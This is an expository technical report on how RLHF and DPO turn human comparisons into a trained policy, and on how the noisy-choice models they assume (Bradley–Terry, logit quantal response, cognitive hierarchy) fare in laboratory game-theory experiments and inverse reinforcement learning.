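# Mismatched Rationality Assumptions Between Preference Inference and Policy Optimization

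## How comparisons become a policy

Many AI systems, especially chatbots, are trained partly on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the one that seems better, and thousands of these picks shape what the system later writes. First, preference inference uses the picks to estimate a numerical score for each response. Policy optimization then adjusts the system to favor responses with high scores. Each step needs a rationality assumption, which is a rule for how reliably a chooser takes the higher-scoring option. In preference inference, the chooser is a person who sometimes picks the worse response, so the rule has to allow for mistakes. In policy optimization, the chooser is the trained system, and the rule doesn't have to allow for the same mistakes, or for any.

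The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the clip they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to score with a handwritten formula. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT, using judgments from about 40 contractors, and ChatGPT built on that work. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) as also including imitation of example answers and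 reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preferences are still used where quality is hard to specify.

The prompt, $x$, is the text that a user sends, and a response, $y$, is a complete answer to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed, and the person preferred the second answer. Whoever makes such a judgment is an annotator. In most of the popular datasets for the one-step training method described below, the annotator is a model standing in for a person. The policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the system being trained, represented by the probability that it gives each response to a prompt. The reward, $r(x,y)$, is the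 score for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody observes the reward. Annotators supply only picks, and the picks conflict, because two people (or one person on two days) may choose differently. Inference therefore starts from an assumption about how rewards produce picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing the strength of a response as $e^{\beta r}$ gives

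$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta r(x,A)}}{e^{\beta r(x,A)} + e^{\beta r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) justifies the logistic shape by tying it to Gumbel-distributed random noise in each valuation.

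The coefficient $\beta$, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the reward gap between two responses affects the annotator's choice. At $\beta = 0$ the annotator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the higher-reward response approaches 1. Most descriptions of RLHF leave $\beta$ out of the formula, which amounts to assuming that it equals 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. They can leave it out because $\beta$ only multiplies the reward gap. Comparisons alone determine only the product of the two, so they cannot distinguish a careful annotator facing a small gap from a careless one facing a large gap.

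Fitting the reward is then a standard statistical exercise. Suppose the data hold $n$ comparisons, and in comparison $i$ the annotator preferred response $y_i^w$ (the winner) to $y_i^l$ (the loser). The log-likelihood of a candidate reward function is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x_i, y_i^w) - r(x_i, y_i^l)]\big),$$

and the fitted reward is the one that makes this sum as large as possible, or in other words the one under which the recorded picks were least surprising. In practice $r$ is a neural network, the reward model. Engineers take a language model, remove its last layer and put in its place a small one that outputs a single number. The network scores the winner and the loser of each comparison, and the training algorithm pushes the two scores apart. The size of the push is proportional to the probability that the current scores give to the wrong outcome. A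 pick that the model already expected with 99% confidence hardly moves it, while a pick that it thought unlikely moves it a good deal.

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that annotators prefer A in 75% of comparisons. Set $\beta = 1$ and write $\Delta$ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The average log-likelihood per comparison is

$$0.75 \log \sigma(\Delta) + 0.25 \log\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

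Its slope in $\Delta$ is $0.75 - \sigma(\Delta)$, so the maximum lies where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75$. Solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

The same thing happens for any win rate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators that covers the same training method, describes fitting as adjusting the model's win probabilities until they match those in the data. The reward gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds of winning. If A had won 90% of the time, the gap would be $\ln 9$, about 2.20. The gap measures how lopsided the vote was. It can be treated as a measure of how much better A is only if annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

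A 75% split is an ordinary amount of inconsistency. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and the annotators chose independently, that rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16, so a 75% pair is somewhat more evenly split than the typical one. A real reward model also rarely has a hundred votes on a single pair. The paper's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons, and the network has to pool information from similar prompts and responses.

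The gap of 1.10 depends on the assumed annotator as much as on the votes. Christiano and colleagues modified the plain formula by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show, because people keep making occasional slips even when one option is plainly better. Under that assumption the predicted win rate is $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$, and the same 75% of wins for A gives a larger gap of $\ln 3.5$, about 1.25.

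The comparisons leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, but this is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between rewards, so it doesn't change the predicted choices. Engineers set the level by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the rewards so that human-written answers averaged zero.

### From a reward to a policy

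The second stage uses no human judgments. It draws a prompt, lets the policy produce a response, has the reward model score it, and changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm in the early systems was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can go. What matters more here is the target that the algorithm aims at:

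$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage, with weight $\tau > 0$. Much of the literature also writes this weight as $\beta$, although it is unrelated to the annotator's $\beta$. This report follows Liu and colleagues in using $\tau$ to keep the two apart.

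Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Each response has a ratio, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference gives A and B half the time each, a policy that gives A three times in four has a divergence of about 0.13, and one that always gives A has a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If a new policy spends half its answers on a response that the reference gave once in a million, the divergence is about 6.2. So the penalty is fairly small for a policy that drops some of the reference's responses and large for one that starts giving responses the reference almost never gave.

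The severity has a practical reason. Annotators judged responses that came mostly from the reference policy or something close to it, so the reward model's scores can be trusted only for similar responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives keeping the policy within that range as one purpose of the penalty and preserving variety in the responses as another. Lambert notes that too much optimization can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. Most RLHF implementations still included a KL penalty of this kind in 2026.

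The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt and write the divergence out as an average over the policy's own responses. Both terms are then averages of the same kind and combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\tau\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}\right].$$

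The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, repairs that. Call the result $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The objective equals $\tau \log Z(x) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

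The formula multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. The constant that stage one left undetermined cancels here too, since it multiplies every term and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. A trained network only approximates $\pi^*$. The formula assumes a policy that can take on any set of probabilities, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write, which is too many to add up. Engineers therefore use reinforcement learning even though the formula already gives the optimal policy.

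### Both stages in one loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum. Instead of computing the policy from the reward, they solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\tau \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses. Subtracting the reward of the loser from the reward of the winner removes it. Putting that difference into the likelihood from stage one, with $\beta = 1$, leaves a loss (a quantity for training to make small) that contains no reward model at all:

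$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right).$$

This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, as if sorting winners from losers. The reward is implicit in the policy and equals $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. In the running example, the loss is smallest when this implicit reward is $\ln 3$ higher for A than for B, the same gap that a separate reward model would have found. If $\beta$ stays in the formula, it appears only in the product $\beta\tau$, so a single number represents both the reliability of the annotators and the weight of the penalty, and this double role is easy to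 overlook.

DPO is simpler than the two-stage version and needs less compute, and many developers have adopted it, including Meta for Llama 3 Instruct. Lambert reports that it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. The two methods have the same optimum, but training can follow different paths and end at different policies. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the exact solution, not during training, and in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, though it lowers the rejected ones more. Despite these differences, both methods make the same assumptions.

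### Two models of choice

The pipeline therefore contains two rules that turn a reward gap into choices. For an annotator, the odds of picking A over B are

$$\frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{P(B \succ A \mid x)} = e^{\beta\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]},$$

and for the optimized policy, the odds of producing A rather than B are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\; e^{[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]/\tau}.$$

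The two rules look alike, with $1/\tau$ in the policy's rule where the annotator's has $\beta$. The annotator's rule is a hypothesis about people, and if it is false, the rewards inferred in stage one will be wrong in some way. The policy's rule follows from an objective that engineers chose, and they can set its weight $\tau$ without knowing anything about the annotators. It also includes the reference policy's probabilities, which have no counterpart in the annotator's rule. A response that won 75% of its comparisons need not appear in 75% of the policy's answers, and it may well appear more often, an effect known as sharpening. The question is when such a difference between the two rules is harmless or even intended, and when it is an error that optimization carries into the system's behavior.

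## Quantal response theory

Long before RLHF, psychologists devised the rule it assumes for annotators to describe how people compare lights and sounds, and economists adopted it to predict how commuters travel. Game theorists call a rule of this kind a quantal response, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Their laboratory experiments are useful here because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can therefore check whether people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern. Researchers can't run that check directly on annotators because the annotators' rewards are unknown.

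### Where the logistic rule comes from

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces noisy choice to experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People rarely err when the difference is large, but their accuracy falls toward chance as it shrinks. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this by proposing that each stimulus produces an impression equal to its true intensity plus a random disturbance, and that the person reports whichever impression is stronger. He assumed the disturbances were normally distributed. He also applied the idea to judgments that have no physical scale, such as which of two crimes is more serious, which are closer to the judgments annotators make.

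Duncan Luce started somewhere else in 1959. Instead of describing what goes on in the chooser's head, Luce imposed a condition on the choice probabilities. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the relative odds of two options not depend on which other options are available. If $P(A; S)$ is the probability of choosing A from a set $S$, then for every $S$ that contains both A and B,

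$$\frac{P(A; S)}{P(B; S)} = \frac{P(A; \{A,B\})}{P(B; \{A,B\})}.$$

A diner who orders soup three times as often as salad must still do so after the restaurant adds pasta, no matter how often the diner orders pasta.

This condition nearly settles the formula. Pick any option O as a yardstick, and let $v(A)$ be the odds of A against O. IIA then makes the odds of A against B equal to $v(A)/v(B)$ in every set, and since the probabilities must add up to 1,

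$$P(A; S) = \frac{v(A)}{\sum_{B \in S} v(B)}.$$

With two options, the logit choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model. The rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which is implausible when some options are near-duplicates, as Gérard Debreu objected in 1960.

How $v$ depends on the payoffs remains open. The simplest version sets $v(r) = r$. With payoffs of 1 and 3, the better option is then chosen 75% of the time, but adding 10 to both payoffs cuts its share to 54%, and negative payoffs can produce numbers that are not probabilities. If adding a constant to every payoff must not change the choice probabilities, then for each constant $c$ the ratio $v(r+c)/v(r)$ must be the same for every $r$. The only continuous functions with that property are exponentials, $v(r) = a e^{\beta r}$. This gives the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit rule and usually write with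 λ instead of β.

The economist Daniel McFadden arrived at the same formula in the 1970s, using random disturbances like Thurstone's. In a random utility model, the chooser takes the option with the highest total $\beta r_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is the disturbance. McFadden was studying how people choose between means of transport. The disturbance stood mostly for things the researcher could not see, such as one traveler's dislike of buses, and did not have to represent a mistake.

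To get the logit rule, suppose that the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape for which the probability of a value below $\varepsilon$ is $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. Option $j$ wins if every rival's total is lower. When its own random term equals $\varepsilon$, rival $k$ falls short with probability $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon} e^{\beta(r_k - r_j)})$. Independence means that these probabilities multiply. Averaging the product over the possible values of $\varepsilon$, whose density is $e^{-\varepsilon}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$, gives

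$$P(j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon} \exp\!\big(-S_j e^{-\varepsilon}\big)\, d\varepsilon, \qquad S_j = \sum_k e^{\beta (r_k - r_j)}.$$

The sum includes $j$ itself. Substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$ turns this into an elementary integral:

$$P(j) = \int_0^\infty e^{-S_j t}\, dt = \frac{1}{S_j} = \frac{e^{\beta r_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta r_k}}.$$

A standard Gumbel variable has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the noise has a standard deviation of about $1.28/\beta$ in reward units.

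John Yellott proved the converse in 1977. If the random terms are independent and identically distributed, and choices among three or more options obey Luce's axiom, then the noise must be Gumbel. Choices between pairs are not enough to establish this, because they depend only on the difference between two random terms, and some other distributions also have logistic differences. An annotator's paired choices therefore do not determine how they would choose from a longer list.

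Paired choices also do little to distinguish Thurstone's model from Luce's. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. Under Luce's logit rule the odds multiply, 3 times 3, so A should beat C 90% of the time. With Thurstone's normal noise the answer is 91%. Telling these apart would take thousands of comparisons.

*Homogeneity Bias* notes that the logit rule can also be derived by assuming that players maximize perfectly but must spend effort to carry out any strategy they want. The KL-penalized objective of RLHF has this form, with divergence from the reference policy as the effort. The same exponential formula can therefore describe imprecise perception, tastes that the researcher has not measured, or careful optimization that takes effort into account, and choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

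### Games between noisy choosers

When one person's payoff depends on what another person does, noise has a further effect, because each player has reason to respond to the other's mistakes. The standard solution of a game, Nash equilibrium, leaves mistakes out. Each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the best responses with quantal responses. Let $s_i(a)$ be the probability that player $i$ takes action $a$, and let $u_i(a, s_{-i})$ be the expected payoff of that action given how the other players actually behave. A logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of probabilities satisfying

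$$s_i(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i(a,\, s_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u_i(b,\, s_{-i})}} \qquad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a.$$

A QRE is a fixed point because the choice probabilities determine the expected payoffs, and those payoffs must produce the same probabilities. At least one always exists, by the same kind of fixed-point theorem that guarantees a Nash equilibrium. At β = 0, every player chooses uniformly at random. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as β goes to infinity, and that in almost every game the path starting at β = 0 leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

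Matching pennies shows how much the noise can change. Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let $q$ be the probability of Up and $p$ the probability of Left. Row expects $9p$ from Up and $1-p$ from Down. Column expects $1-q$ from Left and $q$ from Right. No pair of fixed choices is stable, since one player always wants to switch, so both players randomize in the Nash equilibrium. Each will randomize only if both options have the same expected payoff. For Row that means $9p = 1-p$, so $p = 0.1$. For Column it means $1-q = q$, so $q = 0.5$. Oddly, Row's prize of 9 has no effect on Row's own behavior. If the prize fell to 4, Column would play Left 20% of the time instead of 10%, and Row would still play Up half the time.

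With the logistic function $\sigma$, the QRE conditions are

$$q = \sigma\big(\beta(10p - 1)\big), \qquad p = \sigma\big(\beta(1 - 2q)\big).$$

At β = 1 the solution is about $q = 0.89$ and $p = 0.31$. To check it, suppose that Column plays Left 31% of the time. Up is then worth 2.8 to Row and Down 0.7, a gap of 2.1, and the logistic function turns that gap into 89%. For Column, meanwhile, Right is worth 0.89 and Left only 0.11, and the resulting gap of −0.79 gives 31% Left. Solving the same equations for other values of β gives:

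| β | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| infinity | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Column's share of Left falls steadily toward its Nash value, but Row's share of Up rises well above one half before returning to it. A Column player who makes mistakes plays Left far more than 10% of the time, and Row can win 9 each time that happens. Row's advantage disappears only when Column becomes precise enough to punish Up reliably. Calculating the Nash equilibrium and then adding noise would miss this rise, because symmetrical noise around 50% leaves Up at 50%.

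### Tests with known payoffs

Jack Ochs ran this game in 1995, along with versions in which Row's prize was 1 or 4. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes the design. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role and facing random opponents. Row players chose Up more often when Row's prize was larger, which QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium rules out. But QRE overestimates the effect. A single noise level fitted to Ochs's data, equivalent to a β of about 1.5, predicts a stronger tendency to choose Up than the players showed.

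The version with a prize of 4, for which the Nash prediction is 50% Up and 20% Left, also shows how unstable a fitted β can be. In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for this game by searching for the β whose equilibrium best matches the observed frequencies. Turocy then tried a quicker method, which calculates each action's expected payoff from the opponent's observed frequencies and fits β to the choices directly.

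| Rounds | Up | Left | β, equilibrium method | β, payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 0 |

(These values use payoffs converted to US cents at 1982 prices, so they are not on the same scale as the 1.5 above.) For the last four rounds, the equilibrium method indicates perfect rationality and the payoff method indicates pure chance, from the same choices. Row players mostly chose Down, although Up paid better given how Column was playing, and Column players mostly chose Right, although Left paid better given how Row was playing. No positive β can produce that pattern. The payoff method therefore gives an estimate of zero, while the equilibrium method gives the nearest point it can reach, the Nash equilibrium.

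β is hard to estimate precisely from a small sample, even when the model itself generated the data. Turocy simulated players with a true β of 1.5 and estimated it from 50 plays, repeating this 100 times. The estimates averaged 1.50 with the equilibrium method and 1.35 with the payoff method, but individual estimates ranged from 0 to above 5. Bland and Turocy (2024) discuss in more detail how to interpret the two methods when they use the same data.

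Goeree and colleagues suggest that Ochs's players responded less to the large prize than the logit rule predicts because they were risk averse. The theory needs the players' utilities, but the experimenter knows only the payments. If the utility of a payment $x$ is $x^{1-r}$, then at their estimate for Ochs's data, $r = 0.42$, a prize of 9 is worth only about 3.6 times as much as a prize of 1. They designed a new game to separate risk aversion from noise, in which each player had a safe action, paying 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, paying 10 or 370. They proved that without risk aversion, any QRE whose noise favors neither action has Column choosing the risky action at least half the time. In the experiment, Column players chose it 35% of the time, and they chose the safe action more often in all six sessions. Adding risk aversion corrected the fit, with estimates of $r$ between 0.42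 and 0.44 in three separate sets of experiments. The same players' choices between simple lotteries gave a somewhat lower value, 0.31. Risk aversion alone cannot explain Ochs's results, however, since it leaves Row's Nash probability at one half. This evidence suggests that people do make noisy choices, but that a researcher who has their utilities wrong will mistake part of that error for noise.

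A more direct test varies the size of the payoffs. In the logit rule β multiplies the payoff gap, so quadrupling every payment should have the same effect as quadrupling β. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey 1999, published in a journal in 2000) tested this prediction. One game was the matching pennies game above with each point worth ten cents, and another paid four times as much in every cell. As the table of equilibria shows, a higher β should push Left down toward 10%. But in the session results, which Goeree and colleagues reprint, Left averaged 23% with small payments and 26% with large ones, while Up went from 64% to 59%. Even with the small payments, no single β in the logit equilibrium produces both 64% Up and 23% Left.

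Two explanations are consistent with this failure. McKelvey and colleagues let β differ from person to person, which fit the data significantly better. Goeree and colleagues kept one β and added risk aversion, which can offset the sharpening effect of larger payments almost exactly. Evidence from other settings is mixed. When Susan Laury and Charles Holt raised lottery prizes from several dollars to several hundred, people's choices became no less variable, which suggests that noise grows with the stakes. But in the centipede game, where two players take turns either claiming a growing pot or passing it on, players stopped earlier (as Nash equilibrium predicts) when thousands of dollars were at stake. Researchers who assume that β is constant across small and large stakes therefore have to check this in each setting.

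The theory has also had successes. In the traveler's dilemma, two people separately name a sum of money. Both receive the lower of the two sums, except that whoever named less gets a bonus and the other pays an equal penalty. In the Nash equilibrium, both name the minimum, however small the bonus. Laboratory players instead name high sums when the bonus is small and low sums when it is large. In 1999, Monica Capra and colleagues reproduced this pattern using the same noise distribution for all bonus sizes. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to one game, because they could not adjust the noise for each bonus size.

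### Noise that can fit anything

Most of the early evidence for QRE consisted of good fits to one game at a time. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that such a fit is in general no evidence for the theory. For any finite game and any choice frequencies in which every action sometimes occurs, there is a mean-zero noise distribution that makes those frequencies a QRE. This holds even if the noise must be independent across actions, or if it must have the same distribution for every action. Imposing both requirements does restrict what QRE can fit.

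The proof takes the observed frequencies as given, which fixes the expected payoff of every action. The game then splits into separate one-person choices, and the proof constructs noise that makes each person choose as observed. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, illustrate this with two options worth 1 and 2 and a person who picks the worse option 90% of the time. The better option gets no noise. The worse one gets a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Nine times in ten, the worse option therefore appears to be worth 3, and the person chooses it over the option worth 2.

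Identically distributed disturbances can produce the same result if they are correlated. Suppose the better option's disturbance is drawn uniformly from 0 to 20, and the worse option's is 2 units higher, wrapping around to 0 when it passes 20. Both disturbances then have the same distribution, and subtracting 10 from each gives them mean zero. The worse option's disturbance is 2 units higher unless it wraps around, which happens one time in ten, so the worse option is again chosen 90% of the time.

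Haile and colleagues did not regard this as a refutation of QRE. Laboratory researchers know the payoffs and almost always assume independent, identical noise, and under that assumption QRE rules out some patterns of choice. The result is more serious for anyone who wants to infer payoffs from behavior. If every set of payoffs is compatible with every pattern of choice, observed choices from one set of options provide no information about the payoffs. The result covers a single person choosing alone, so it also applies to annotators. A reward model can learn from comparisons because of the assumption about noise and the assumption that the same noise applies across many prompts and responses.

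Goeree and colleagues answered an early draft of this argument by placing conditions directly on choice probabilities and leaving the noise unspecified. In a regular QRE, every action has some chance of being played, and the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs. Raising an action's payoff while the others stay fixed makes that action more likely. Of any two actions, the one with the higher expected payoff is always more likely to be played. This last condition, called monotonicity, excludes the rigged examples above.

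These conditions restrict behavior even though they specify no formula. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, they allow only outcomes in which Up has a probability of at least 0.5 and Left has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, which is a fifth of all possible outcomes. (Goeree and colleagues calculate a sixth for a version with slightly different payoffs.) The conditions also require Up to become more common as its prize grows, as it did in Ochs's experiment. The frequencies in the last four rounds of the table of Ochs's data would violate monotonicity if they were the players' true probabilities.

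Monotonicity is still an assumption about people, and ordinary noise can violate it. For example, three options might be worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal disturbances that have a variance of 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the other two. The worst option would then be chosen about a quarter of the time, and the middle option almost never. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such behavior, but someone who finds some options much harder to judge than others would have noise of this kind.

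The 2018 primer goes further and calls the criticism irrelevant, because standard practice assumes independent and identical noise anyway. Standard practice does assume this, but the assumption rules out many patterns of behavior in some games and very few in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, as the primer acknowledges, every cooperation rate below one half is consistent with some QRE. Haile and colleagues describe a game with three actions, one of which the logit rule almost never picks for most values of β. Adjusting β then produces nearly any split between the other two, as long as the action with the higher payoff gets the larger share, so a good fit in this game mostly confirms that people avoid a bad action.

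Haile and colleagues recommend testing across games while holding the noise distribution fixed. If one action's expected payoff then rises relative to all the others, people must play it more often. A similar test for a single chooser is to remove an option. Under random utility with stable noise, this can never make a remaining option less popular. Many QRE studies had avoided such tests by estimating a new β for every version of a game. Studies that held the noise fixed had mixed results. QRE succeeded in the traveler's dilemma, but a study of auctions statistically rejected it, and it predicted poorly across a wider collection of games.

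### Mistaken beliefs instead of noise

In QRE, players err in choosing but are right about how often others err. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, places the error in players' beliefs instead. Step-0 players choose at random. Players at higher steps choose their best option without error, but they believe that all their opponents think fewer steps ahead than they do. Step-1 players best respond to step-0 players, step-2 players best respond to a mixture of steps 0 and 1, and so on.

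This model gives nearly the same answer as the logit equilibrium in the matching pennies game with a prize of 9. A Row player at step 1 expects Left half the time and chooses Up. Row players at every higher step also expect Left more than 10% of the time, so they choose Up too. A Column player at step 1 expects Up half the time, is indifferent, and tosses a coin. From step 2 on, Column players expect mostly Up and choose Right. If the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, which Camerer and colleagues found to work in many games, about 22% of people are at step 0 and 33% at step 1. The overall frequencies are then 89% Up and 28% Left, compared with 89% and 31% in the logit equilibrium at β = 1.

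*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) showed that QRE and cognitive hierarchy belong to one larger family of models, in which people differ in β and each person may be unable to imagine others with a β above some limit. If everyone has the same β and correct beliefs, the result is the ordinary logit QRE. Cognitive hierarchy is the limiting case in which everyone except the random players responds perfectly to beliefs that leave out more sophisticated opponents. In new experiments designed to tell the models apart, the models fitted about equally well in most games, but some games gave significant evidence that people differ in β and underestimate others.

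So a good fit does not show that the noise story is true, and the difference between the stories matters to anyone inferring payoffs from choices. Suppose an analyst sees 89% Up without knowing Row's payoffs. Using the logit rule at β = 1, the analyst would infer a payoff gap of 2.1 in favor of Up. In the cognitive hierarchy, 89% would choose Up whether it were slightly or vastly better, as long as it looked better to everyone past step 0. The analyst could then infer which action people think is better and how many of them choose at random, but not the size of the gap.

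## The noisily rational annotator and the coefficient β

Roboticists were using the logit rule to infer people's goals from their actions years before anyone trained a chatbot on comparisons. A person drives a car or guides a robot arm, and a program searches for a reward that would make those actions sensible. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behavior.

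The first methods, such as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's from 2000, assumed that the person acts optimally. That assumption causes two problems. Many rewards fit the same behavior (if every action is worth nothing, any behavior is optimal), and a single slip rules out the true reward. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir dealt with both problems using a Bayesian method. It gives each candidate reward a prior probability and assumes that a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward still within reach after that action. Bayes' rule then favors the rewards under which the observed actions were likely, so a slip makes the true reward less probable without ruling it out.

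Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at an exponential formula in 2008 from a different starting point. They described each possible route $\xi$ by a list of features $f(\xi)$, such as the miles of highway, and measured the average features of the routes that real drivers took. Many probability distributions over routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues picked the one with the largest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the averages. Maximizing the entropy $-\sum_\xi p(\xi)\log p(\xi)$ under these constraints requires, for every route,

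$$-\log p(\xi) - 1 + \mu + \theta \cdot f(\xi) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\xi) \propto e^{\theta \cdot f(\xi)}.$$

The multiplier $\mu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the multipliers $\theta$ make the averages match. The product $\theta \cdot f(\xi)$ serves as the reward, with β already included. Because this derivation uses no facts about human error, it supports the formula as a cautious default but isn't evidence that people err in this way.

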